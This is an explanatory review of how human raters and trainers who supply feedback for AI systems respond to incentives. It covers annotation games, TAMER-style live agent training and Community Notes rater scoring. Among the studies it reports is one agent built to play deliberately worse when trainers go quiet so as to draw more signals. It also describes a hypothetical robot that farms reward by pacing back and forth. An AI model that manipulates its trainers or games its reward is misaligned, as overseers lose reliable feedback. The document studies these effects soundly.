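The ordinary photograph probably failed because it revealed the answer too soon. Workers who guessed correctly had typically completed only five clips, compared with 21 for the article text and 24 for the scrambled photograph. The question alone failed because it gave workers no new clues to look forward to.

Law and colleagues also found signs that curiosity helps less when the material is already interesting. With an article on imposter syndrome, 65 of about 100 workers finished without a puzzle and 60 finished with the gradually revealed text. With a health article, the same puzzle raised the number from 36 to 49. But workers in a pilot study had rated the two articles almost equally interesting, so interest explains only part of the difference.

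The researchers worry that such designs may lead people to do more work for less pay. In their experiment, each clip took about a minute, so workers who kept going after the third clip earned roughly 60 cents an hour. An operator who uses curiosity to motivate workers should pay fairly for the extra work.

At the end of each batch, the operator could reveal something to the people who judge AI answers, such as how a conversation continued. The reveal should not influence their later judgements. For example, raters who learn which company's model wrote each answer may start to recognise a model's style and favour that model.

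### Game rewards in recent AI annotation

Zhou collected GameLabel-10K, the set of image preferences from a mobile game, by letting players label images instead of watching advertisements. Players earned game currency according to their accuracy on check items, in which one of the two images came from a completely different prompt. Those who did badly lost access to labelling and went back to watching advertisements.

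In three weeks, 188 players gave more than 16,000 answers, including about 6,000 to check items. Zhou estimates that this cost the game only about $8 in lost advertising revenue. However, 16 players gave almost half of the answers, and one gave more than 2,000. A model trained on such data may learn the tastes of a few enthusiasts. An operator could prevent this by limiting how many answers it takes from each player.

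The quality of the labels is less impressive. The average player was right on 74% of the check items. Poor players soon lost access, so the average label came from someone with 83% accuracy. But guessing would score 50%, and one image in each check pair had nothing to do with the prompt. If all the mistakes came from guessing, the average label came from someone who guessed on about a third of the check items. The check items also don't measure how well players chose between two images that both fitted the prompt.

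Zhou originally let players call a pair a tie, but removed the option because some chose it even when one image was clearly better. This stopped players from using ties to earn currency easily, but it also forced them to pick an image even when they had no preference. The project had no control group of unrewarded players or paid raters, so it shows that a game can produce cheap labels, but not that the rewards improved their quantity or quality.

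*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) used a gentler design that kept the game elements off the labelling page. Students on hourly pay judged how clearly Mount Fuji was visible in webcam images. A separate display showed their shared progress as a path up a mountain, along with a leaderboard, the group's speed and the group's agreement with a reference. About one image in ten was a hidden gold item that one of the researchers had already labelled.

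Across seven sessions, 22 people supplied 23,894 labels. The fairest comparison is between two remote sessions, one with the display and one without.

| | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 7 |
| Median active time per person | 118 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Labels per active hour | 397 | 415 |
| Exact agreement with the reference | 50% | 51% |

People worked longer when the display was available, at about the same speed and with about the same agreement. But the researchers did not assign people to sessions at random, and they warn against concluding that the display caused people to work longer. The session with the display was open for 4.1 hours, while the session without it was open for 2.9 hours and began with repeated server restarts. Nobody recorded who looked at the display.

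The gold answers would have made a poor basis for ranking individuals. When the researcher who had written them labelled 232 of the images again three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed. Students agreed with the gold answers between 42% and 62% of the time. Each student's score was based on about 100 gold answers, which gives a standard error of around 5 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a range of about 20 points. Grouping the labels into "good" and "poor" visibility raised agreement to about 90%. An operator should find out which distinctions raters can make consistently and award points only for those.

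### Do rewards make raters care less?

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on external rewards damages the data that operators want to improve. It draws on an experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Those who had expected a reward later chose to draw less than those who had received no reward or an unexpected one. The drawings they made for the reward were also rated slightly lower.

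Santy and colleagues believe that something similar happens on labelling platforms. As money replaces interest in the work as the workers' motivation, operators raise rewards and tighten control to maintain quality. Workers then concentrate on finishing quickly, and some have a chatbot write their answers. The researchers recommend designing work that people want to do for its own sake, perhaps as a game, and using small incentives only as support.

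Unlike drawing, most rating work is something few people would do without pay, so a reward can't reduce an interest that raters never had. The children also showed less interest after the rewards stopped, whereas an operator can keep paying for as long as it needs labels. Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit as places where unpaid people produce good material, but those people choose their own subjects and might not volunteer to check 500 answers about tax law.

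Direct evidence from raters also suggests that money works better than social appeals. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested many incentives on online workers, in an experiment summarised in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect on performance, while a few well-designed financial ones made a substantial difference. One of the two most successful schemes told workers they would lose money for disagreeing with others. Horton and Shaw, in *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, list competition for status among the schemes they tested, but it was not one of the top two. Games also have a limited record as a replacement for pay, and Santy and colleagues say they know of no lasting effort to collect machine learning data through them.

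Their warning about chatbots is harder to address. In the earlier points example, suppose a rater pastes each item into a chatbot, takes 10 seconds per label and is right 90% of the time. With the 400-point penalty, this rater earns 2,160 points an hour, three times as much as the careful rater. Raising the penalty doesn't remove this advantage, because both raters make mistakes at the same rate. The labels also score well on the gold questions, even though they don't provide the human judgement the developer is paying for.

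None of these experiments tested whether raters who enjoy their work are less likely to use a chatbot. An operator could test whether points increase chatbot use by randomly assigning raters to receive either points per label or a flat hourly rate. Both groups would see some items on which popular chatbots make a recognisable mistake. If the mistake appears more often in the points group, the operator should stop rewarding volume.

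## Showing trainers how an agent responds to their signals

In live training, a person called the trainer watches an AI agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts, usually by pressing a key. The agent learns from these signals, so the trainer soon sees its behaviour change. Unlike image labellers, who learn whether their labels were good only if the operator tells them, trainers can judge their signals by watching the agent, though they may misread what they see.

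*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) lists uses such as teaching robots to dance and adapting dialogue systems. The main experiments on trainers date from 2012 to 2020 and used agents that played video games or walked around small grids. Chatbots usually learn from judgements that raters supplied beforehand, so the scores these small agents reached are weak evidence about chatbots, but the trainers' habits are more likely to carry over.

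### How TAMER learns from signals

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a popular method for live training, in 2009. It treats each signal as a label for what the agent has just done, and fits a model that predicts the signal for any action in any situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. In its simplest form, each signal changes the prediction as follows:

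new prediction = old prediction + α × (signal − old prediction)

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. If the model predicts 2 for a move, the trainer gives it 4 and α is 0.1, the new prediction is 2.2.

Most reinforcement learning methods instead try to collect as much reward as possible over time, which can go wrong when people give the rewards. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +2 for a step towards a door and −1 for a step back. A robot that maximises its total can walk back and forth forever rather than go through the door, because it gains a point on each round trip. TAMER considers only the next signal, so it always prefers the step forward. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, explain that this works because trainers have already considered an action's long-term effects when they judge it.

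### Matching delayed signals to actions

A trainer needs time to see an action, judge it and press a key. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In Tetris, where each piece takes a while to fall, the software can apply the signal to the last piece placed. But the robot in the study chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it chose about 18 actions in the time between the shortest and longest typical delays.

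For fast agents, TAMER divides the credit for a signal among recent actions. Each action gets a share equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to something that happened during it:

credit = probability that the delay is between the time since the action ended and the time since it began.

Suppose that a trainer's reaction delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, that each action lasts 0.5 seconds, and that the trainer presses the key 0.3 seconds after the current action began. The trainer is reacting to the current action only if the delay was between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. That is 0.1 seconds of a 0.6-second range, so the current action gets 1/6 of the credit. The previous action took place between 0.8 and 0.3 seconds before the key press, which covers the other 0.5 seconds, so it gets 5/6. If the signal was a punishment of −1, TAMER records −1/6 for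 the current action and −5/6 for the previous one.

These shares depend heavily on the assumed delay. The table applies three different assumptions to the same key press.

| Assumed delay | Current action | Previous action | Two actions back | Three actions back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.4 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

If a trainer takes 0.8 to 1.4 seconds to respond, perhaps because the behaviour is hard to judge, software that assumes a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds attributes all the feedback to the wrong actions. If a robot hits a wall and then backs away, the software would apply the trainer's punishment to the backing away, and the robot would learn not to do it. The trainer would see the robot get worse after a sensible punishment, and might punish it again.

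The delay matters less when actions are slow. Suppose the software ignores the delay and trainers react to moments spread evenly through each action. With delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, about 85% of signals would go to the wrong action if actions last half a second, but only 10% if they last five seconds. These figures are calculated from those assumptions, and real trainers may wait for an action to finish before judging it.

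An operator can measure the delay by having the agent make obvious errors at known times and recording when trainers press the key. Krishna and colleagues did something similar with coloured dots for their fast image-labelling task. But people will probably take longer to respond to subtle mistakes than obvious ones, so the test should include both. Highlighting the action about to receive credit would also let trainers notice when the software has picked the wrong one.

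### Believing that the agent is learning

Knox and colleagues tested whether people signal differently when they know they are teaching. In their study, 57 students at the University of Texas watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed keys to reward or punish its moves. Twenty-seven knew that the agent was learning from them, while the other 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. Some of the researchers expected the teachers to stop signalling once the agent played reasonably well, in which case an operator might get better results by deceiving them. Others expected the teachers to pay more attention.

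The two groups signalled about equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well. Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data support one hypothesis over another, favoured "no difference" by 4.67 to 1 for the frequency of signals and by 4.28 to 1 for performance. Someone who initially thought a difference was as likely as not should now be a little over 80% confident in each case that there is none. This is reasonable evidence, but a small effect is still possible.

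This result is consistent with the finding that crowd workers take less care when they expect their labels to be discarded, because nobody told the critics that their signals would be discarded. The instructions also asked students to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, and both groups did so often, which left little room for the teachers to give more signals. Still, the experiment gives operators no reason to hide from trainers that they are training an agent.

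### An agent that misbehaves when trainers go quiet

In a second experiment, with 79 students, Knox and colleagues tried to get more signals by making the agent play worse whenever the trainer signalled less. If a trainer who had signalled after every piece skipped just one, the agent's measure of signalling fell from 100% to 20%, which made bad moves more likely. The researchers compared this agent with two others. One always made the move it predicted the trainer would like best. The other played badly on a schedule copied from another trainer's session, so its mistakes didn't depend on how often its own trainer signalled.

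Across all the students, neither kind of misbehaviour significantly increased the number of signals, and both kinds of misbehaving agent learned less. The researchers tested what each agent had learned by letting it make its best moves, so its deliberate mistakes did not directly lower its score.

Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misbehaviour can draw more signals, based on a further analysis of only the students who had trained their agents well. It made sense to look at this group separately, because a trainer can't notice deliberate mistakes in an agent that plays badly anyway. Late in training, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. But the analysis included only 10 students with the agent that reacted to silence and 16 with the agent that never misbehaved. The first group signalled more often, though the difference (p < 0.1)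 didn't meet the usual standard for significance.

Even if misbehaviour draws more signals, the extra signals may not be useful. Knox and colleagues suggest that judgements of bad moves help an agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, but it needs to tell the best move from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have judged less carefully. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose relabelling every recorded move with one fixed scoring rule. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the cause would be the moves rather than the trainers' judgements.

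### Showing performance or uncertainty

An operator can also add a display that shows trainers how the agent is doing. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reported an online experiment with two such displays. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) analysed the same 51 trainers in more detail. The trainers taught an agent to play Tetris, as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, another saw a bar chart of its uncertainty about each move, and a control group saw neither.

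The researchers calculated uncertainty with the formula

uncertainty = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances between the current situation and the three most similar situations in which the trainer had given a signal. A trainer could therefore shrink the bar by pressing either key, whether or not the judgement was right.

| | No extra display | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
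|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | Baseline | 220% more | 128% more |
| Signals given | Baseline | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Trainers who saw the uncertainty display gave by far the most signals, but their agents ended up with the lowest average score. Chance is unlikely to explain the extra signals, but it could easily explain the differences in score, since one-sided comparisons with the control group gave p-values of 0.27 and 0.24. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that more signals don't necessarily lead to better learning, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty display made the agents worse or that the performance display made them better.

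Li and colleagues suspect that trainers pressed keys to shrink the uncertainty bar even when they had no opinion about a move. To test this, they added random rewards and punishments to the control group's records, on some of the moves that had received no signal. When they did this for 25% of those moves, the simulated agents' final performance and average uncertainty came close to those of the agents trained with the uncertainty display. The match makes the explanation plausible, but other kinds of poor signalling could produce similar averages. The same percentage also fitted less well later in training, when trainers seemed to press keys at random even more often.

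The researchers sum up the pattern as "you get what you measure". An operator who wants to show uncertainty could add a third key for "no strong opinion" that also shrinks the uncertainty bar, so that trainers don't have to invent a judgement. Pressing it would record that someone had looked at the move without changing what the agent learns. Better still, the bar could depend on whether repeated signals for similar moves agree, so that random presses would keep it high.

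### Competing with family and friends

Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, ran a much larger experiment at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, trained agents to play a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Up to four people, typically relatives or friends, trained separate agents in the same room for 15 minutes. Everyone saw how their own agent was scoring. Some also saw a leaderboard with the names, ranks and latest scores of the others in the room.

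The researchers told about half the visitors that their facial expressions would help train the agent, although it learned only from key presses. Among visitors who were not told this, those with the leaderboard gave slightly more signals (p = 0.05). Among those who were told, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Even the larger effect was tiny (a correlation of 0.10), so the leaderboard accounted for about 1% of the variation in how many signals people gave. Agents trained with the leaderboard also scored a little higher, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group (p = 0.30 and 0.21).

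A later analysis, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), concluded that competition significantly improved learning and helped the best trainers most. This conclusion was based partly on comparing agents within groups defined by the highest game level they usually reached. But the leaderboard could have affected which level an agent reached, so random assignment doesn't fully protect these comparisons from bias. The earlier comparison of all participants is more reliable, and it suggests that any benefit was small.

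Game scores are also an imperfect measure of how well people trained. Average scores rose quickly and then fell, and Li and colleagues observed that many trainers had moved on to more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. To teach this, they had to discourage Mario from running straight to the finish, which earned 100 points. Such trainers would appear to be failing on a leaderboard based on points, even if their agents were learning what they wanted. If trainers are meant to teach their own preferences, the operator should therefore ask each of them whether the agent now behaves as intended, instead of ranking them by a standard score.

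### When the same action earns praise or punishment

TAMER assumes that a trainer judges the same action in the same situation in much the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption on Mechanical Turk. People trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous reward).

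In the first two rounds, depending on the group, the dog walked through the green squares, took a safe but unnecessarily long route, or took the best route. In the third round, the dog took the long route in every group, and the researchers compared the signals for its first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average signal | Median signal |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
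| Took the long, safe route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had previously behaved badly and punish it otherwise. Those whose dog had behaved badly differed clearly from each of the other groups (p < 0.01), though the paper does not state how many people took part. The researchers had also told people beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, so part of the effect may come from the label rather than from watching the dog.

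MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does. They model the signal with a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the agent's usual actions.

Suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 0, the long route 6 and the best route 10. The long route then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually walks through the green squares and −4 for one that usually takes the best route. The advantage is zero for a dog that always takes the long route, but people in the experiment gave such a dog an average of −18.3. Perhaps it annoyed them by ignoring two rounds of correction. The advantage formula explains the switch from reward to punishment, but not how strongly people punish a lack of progress.

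An agent trained with TAMER can unlearn a behaviour if its trainer gives smaller rewards as it improves. Suppose TAMER predicts a signal of 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. The trainer thinks the robot has learned to stay, and now gives only +1 each time it does. With a learning rate of 0.3, the prediction for staying falls to 3.1, 2.5, 2.0 and then 1.7. This is lower than the prediction for moving forward, so the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning in a real robot with a single weak reward.

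Their alternative method, COACH, makes recent actions more likely after any reward and less likely after any punishment. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and only the three simpler ones with TAMER. But one of the researchers did all the training and used techniques that COACH was designed to support, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform with ordinary trainers.

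Raters who score a chatbot over several months might shift their standards, giving the same answer 8 out of 10 when the system is poor and 5 once they are used to better answers. A developer who combined those scores would be mixing two scales. Repeating some early answers in later batches would reveal the shift. The operator should also tell raters whether to reward improvement or judge every answer by a fixed standard.

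### Showing what a signal would do

If trainers misjudge how an agent will react, an operator could show them the effect of a signal before they send it. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, tested this with 791 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants had to teach a virtual dog to walk home from any of four tiles in a row, with the door at the right-hand end. The dog started beside the door, so a trainer who only rewarded it for going home would never teach it what to do on the other tiles. The best strategy, which takes 11 steps on average, is to steer the dog away from the door first, then teach it to go right from each tile.

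The dogs used Q-learning, a method that also takes expected future rewards into account. Chuang and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher could train the dogs equally fast, however much weight they gave to future rewards. But people taught most efficiently when the dogs gave little weight to future rewards and reacted strongly to each new signal. This suggests trainers expect an agent to treat a signal as a comment on its latest action, much as TAMER does.

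Showing teachers in real time how each possible signal would change the dog's internal values helped only weakly. Perhaps knowing the effect of the next signal is not much use to someone who hasn't realised that the dog must first walk away from home. The researchers excluded 203 of 2,247 dogs because the dogs had learned in fewer steps than the best strategy needs, which the researchers attributed mostly to luck and misunderstanding. If the display helped some people finish quickly, excluding these dogs could have hidden part of the benefit.

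### What people infer from watching an agent learn

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, studied what people think is happening when they watch an agent learn. They first showed nine people videos of a simple agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. The viewers imagined they were its teachers but could not send it signals. Nearly half of their comments concerned the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions or how it learned. Some viewers thought the agent had goals that it did not have. One thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its rewards did not include safety.

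The question "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" may have encouraged viewers to describe the agent as if it were a person. In a second study with 34 people, the researchers replaced the human-like figure with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. The same four themes appeared in the 816 responses. Participants didn't train the agent in either study, so the results don't show how much these misunderstandings affect the signals trainers give.

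Dividing the videos into shorter clips produced about three times as many comments in the first study, but that figure is rough because the study had only nine people. An operator could check trainers' understanding by pausing a short clip before an important decision and asking what the agent will do next. Trainers who often predict wrongly may be rewarding progress that has not happened, or correcting mistakes that the agent no longer makes.

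## Scoring raters on early agreement in Community Notes

In Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers on the social network X write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes. X scores raters by how often their early ratings match the status a note later reaches, so raters learn about their judgements from what other volunteers decide. About 1.3 million people had joined by November 2025, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board 1* (2025).

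### How X decides which notes to show

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. A majority is not enough. X's *Introduction* to the system explains that a note needs support from people who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings. To find such notes, an algorithm fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

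The algorithm estimates each viewpoint as a positive or negative number, based on who tends to agree with whom. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X shows a note publicly if its estimated helpfulness is at least 0.40 and labels it "Not Helpful" if the estimate is below −0.05. Most other notes stay at "Needs More Ratings".

Suppose the baseline is 0.3, nobody is unusually lenient, and raters have viewpoints of either +0.8 or −0.8. A note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0 gets a predicted rating of 0.8 from both sides, so X shows it. A second note has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of +0.5. Its predicted rating is again 0.8 from raters with the positive viewpoint, but 0 from those with the negative one. X does not show this note, even if the first group outnumbers the second nine to one and the note's average rating is therefore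 0.72.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that X had displayed only 10% of the 437,396 notes studied.

### The two scores and the rule about early ratings

Twitter (now X) introduced a score called Rating Impact in September 2022. New contributors start at zero and can write notes only once they reach five. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. The score falls when the rating is the opposite of that status.

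A second score determines whose ratings X uses in a second round of calculations. An undated copy of X's *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of its documentation, defines it as

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings someone has made and s is how many of them matched the note's final status. The h counts notes that the person rated helpful but that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. X leaves a person's ratings out of the second round if this score is below 0.66. Someone with 90 matches in 100 valid ratings would drop from 0.90 to 0.80 after endorsing one abusive note. With 18 matches in 20, the same mistake would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.40 and exclude them.

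A rating is valid only if the rater makes it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first leaves "Needs More Ratings". The note must also end up as Helpful or Not Helpful, since otherwise there is no verdict for the rating to match. If a note switches between those two statuses, every rating made before the latest switch is valid. X has changed its scoring several times, so the limits may differ today.

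X says the rule is meant to reward quick rating and to stop people from raising their scores by going back to old notes and copying the known result. The limit is 48 hours because X publishes all the ratings after that time. Speed matters to X because notes are most effective when they appear early. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48.

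A late rating still affects the note. The documentation states that valid and invalid ratings have the same impact on a note's status, and that validity matters only for the rater's score. Being late is therefore different from having a score below 0.66, which keeps even a person's early ratings out of the second round. An operator with a similar rule could tell late raters: "Your rating will help decide this note's status. It won't change your own score, because the note already had a status." (This wording is invented.)

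The rule prevents copying, but raters can still guess which notes will be rated Helpful. X shows raters a tab called "Needs Your Help", and its criteria for choosing notes include good early ratings and being close to the threshold for Helpful. Raters who know this could mark notes in the tab as helpful without reading them and expect to match the outcome more often than chance. Adding randomly chosen notes to the tab would make this guess less reliable, but it would also take up raters' time with notes that are unlikely to pass.

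### When it pays to conform or say nothing

Suppose a rater honestly finds a note helpful but thinks there is a 70% chance that it will end up as Not Helpful. To keep the example simple, assume that it will get one status or the other, and that a match earns one point and a mismatch costs one. An honest rating then has an expected score of

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

Rating against their own view earns +0.4 on average, and not rating earns 0. A rater who cares only about the score will conform.

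The published descriptions of Rating Impact give the direction of each change but not its size. The rater helpfulness formula does allow an exact calculation. To stay at 0.66, a rater needs 0.66 matches for every valid rating, so each match puts them 0.34 ahead of that requirement and each mismatch puts them 0.66 behind. Leaving aside the penalty for endorsing abuse, the expected gain from a rating is simply

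chance of a match − 0.66.

| Rater's choice | One point each way, 70% chance the outcome goes against them | 0.66 cutoff, 70% chance | 0.66 cutoff, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate honestly | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Rate as they expect others to | +0.40 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Don't rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the actual cutoff, conforming barely raises a rater's score on average when they are 70% sure of the outcome, and lowers it when they are 60% sure. A rater who wants to protect this score should rate a note only if they are at least 66% sure of its outcome. The formula therefore discourages people from rating notes whose outcome is uncertain, which are the ones where X most needs more judgements.

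The pressure also depends on a rater's record. Someone with 45 matches in 50 valid ratings could have 18 mismatches in a row and still score above 0.66, while someone with 7 matches in 10 would fall below 0.66 after one mismatch. New contributors also need Rating Impact before they can write notes, so they can't avoid rating indefinitely. Their safest course is to rate many notes with obvious outcomes, which teaches them little about difficult ones.

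*Community Notes by X*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system asks people both to rate notes honestly and to predict the group's decision, which can require different answers. One could reply that X wants prediction, since its documentation says that it gives more weight to people who can identify notes that others with different viewpoints will find helpful. Raters may also judge more fairly when they ask whether their opponents would accept a note than when they ask whether they like it themselves.

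But that defence works only while enough raters still read the note and check its sources. Suppose a note makes a surprising but correct claim, and 80% of the people who check it are convinced. If they all reject it because they expect the others to, the note fails. Everyone's score goes up, and nobody learns that most of them found the note convincing.

### The natural experiment of autumn 2022

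Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of conformity in X's public data by comparing ratings from before and after 1 October 2022, a date shortly after Twitter introduced Rating Impact. They reran the Community Notes algorithm for each week to estimate the viewpoint of every rater and note.

Their most direct test followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after that date. The correlation between a person's ratings and how well each note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The share of all raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale also fell, from 41.6% to 36.2%.

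The researchers also compared controversial topics, such as national politics and public health, with other topics.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First notes that became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| First notes that became Helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error when predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Notes on both controversial and uncontroversial topics did better after the change, but the gain was 8.8 percentage points larger for uncontroversial ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1), comparing the 12 weeks on either side of the change. The share of ratings that raters with minority viewpoints gave to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters (p = 0.028), as one would expect if people at risk of a mismatch chose to stay silent.

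Alimohammadi and colleagues read these results as signs that people adapted to the score, and propose a simple model of how:

reported rating = w × own view + (1 − w) × expected outcome.

A rater whose own view is 0.9, who expects 0.3 and who gives their own view a weight of 0.6 would report 0.66, which is closer to "somewhat helpful" than to "helpful". The researchers assume that this weight falls as notes become more controversial, so the ratings lose the most information where people disagree most.

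The evidence that the score caused the changes is much weaker than the evidence that something changed. In the same announcement, Twitter said it would admit larger groups of contributors and show notes to more people. At about that time, it also relaxed its definition of a helpful note, which may have helped uncontroversial notes more than controversial ones because more of them were close to the threshold. New raters with short histories would also make ratings harder to predict. No comparable group of raters was unaffected by all these changes, so the researchers can't separate the effects of each.

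The timing is a particular problem for the test of 1,202 existing raters, which covered ratings from August to the end of December. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the requirement to earn writing ability applied only to new contributors in September and reached existing ones in December. So for most of the "after" period, these raters did not need a good score to keep writing. They may still have cared about the score or expected the rule to be extended to them, but the threat of losing access can't explain much of an immediate change.

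Even if the score did cause the drop in correlation, ratings could have become less dependent on viewpoint because raters started judging notes on their merits, not because they hid their opinions. To tell which happened, researchers would need independent experts to check a sample of notes for accuracy. Fairer raters would have supported accurate notes from the other side more often, while conforming raters would have more often rejected accurate notes that they expected to be unpopular.

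Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint and leniency, instead of by whether they match the outcome. Each rater's weight is 1 divided by the average squared error in predicting their ratings. A rater with an average squared error of 0.04 would count four times as much as one with 0.16, even if the first rater usually disagreed with the majority. In data from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

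This would remove the direct reward for guessing the outcome, but predictable raters aren't always careful. Someone who automatically rejects every note from the other side is very easy to predict. Better predictions of ratings also don't show that the system would display more accurate notes.

### Skipping claims that are hard to check

Raters may also avoid notes because checking them takes work. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) studied about 2,250 vaccine-related posts from eighteen months of Community Notes. For the study, 382 survey participants judged how believable the claims were and how hard they would be to check. Claims that seemed harder to check were significantly less likely to have a note that became public.

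Wack and colleagues attribute this to raters' unwillingness to make the effort. Volunteers can skip any note, and with so many other raters, each can leave the hard cases to someone else, as in a large majority vote. This could be serious, because plausible false claims need correction more than obviously false ones do.

The survey participants were not the people who had rated the notes. A note on a difficult claim may also fail because its author explained it badly, or because raters studied the evidence and disagreed. Wack and colleagues used further analyses, including fact-checks by a language model, to help rule out other explanations, and they describe the pattern as consistent with effort avoidance rather than proof of it. The number of ratings can help distinguish avoidance from disagreement, since hard notes should get few ratings if raters avoid them and many conflicting ratings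 if raters disagree.

The score gives raters a further reason to skip hard notes. X's documentation describes the score, although Wack and colleagues write that nothing on the platform rates the ratings. A match on an easy note counts as much as a match on a hard one, so if a hard note takes ten minutes and an easy one takes one, a rater can get ten matches in the time that one hard note takes. The hard note is also more likely to stay at "Needs More Ratings", in which case the rater gets no credit.

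Higher rewards for rating difficult notes might help, but only if difficulty is measured before the ratings come in. If X defined a difficult note as one with few ratings, raters could earn the extra reward by rating neglected notes without checking them. An operator could instead assign each rater a few notes at random and offer a "could not check this" button that carries no penalty. Records of who pressed it would show which claims need a specialist. A missing rating is less informative, because people may have skipped the note or never seen it.

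### Ratings after a note goes public

After X displays a note, new ratings can still remove it. Of the 43,782 displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, 30.2% later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes about health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by people with many followers.

The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note was first displayed. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39%, with a rise of 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for those that stayed. Most of the new ratings were positive. But while raters whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive, those whose past ratings tended to conflict with the note author's became more negative, especially towards notes that later disappeared.

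Opposing raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings these raters gave after a note was displayed, the estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared rose more than that of the notes that had stayed. They conclude that much of the disappearance is due to polarised rating rather than poor quality.

That calculation shows that opposing raters lowered the notes' scores, but it can't show that they were wrong to do so. A note is supposed to convince people who usually disagree with its author, and a score calculated without those people can't show whether it did. Some of these raters may have first seen the note after it became public and spotted a real error. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

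Some people try to coordinate ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became Helpful about three hours after its author proposed it. The account whose post it corrected then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note down, and after about a day the note lost its Helpful status. The appeal may not have caused the change, since only registered contributors can rate notes. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

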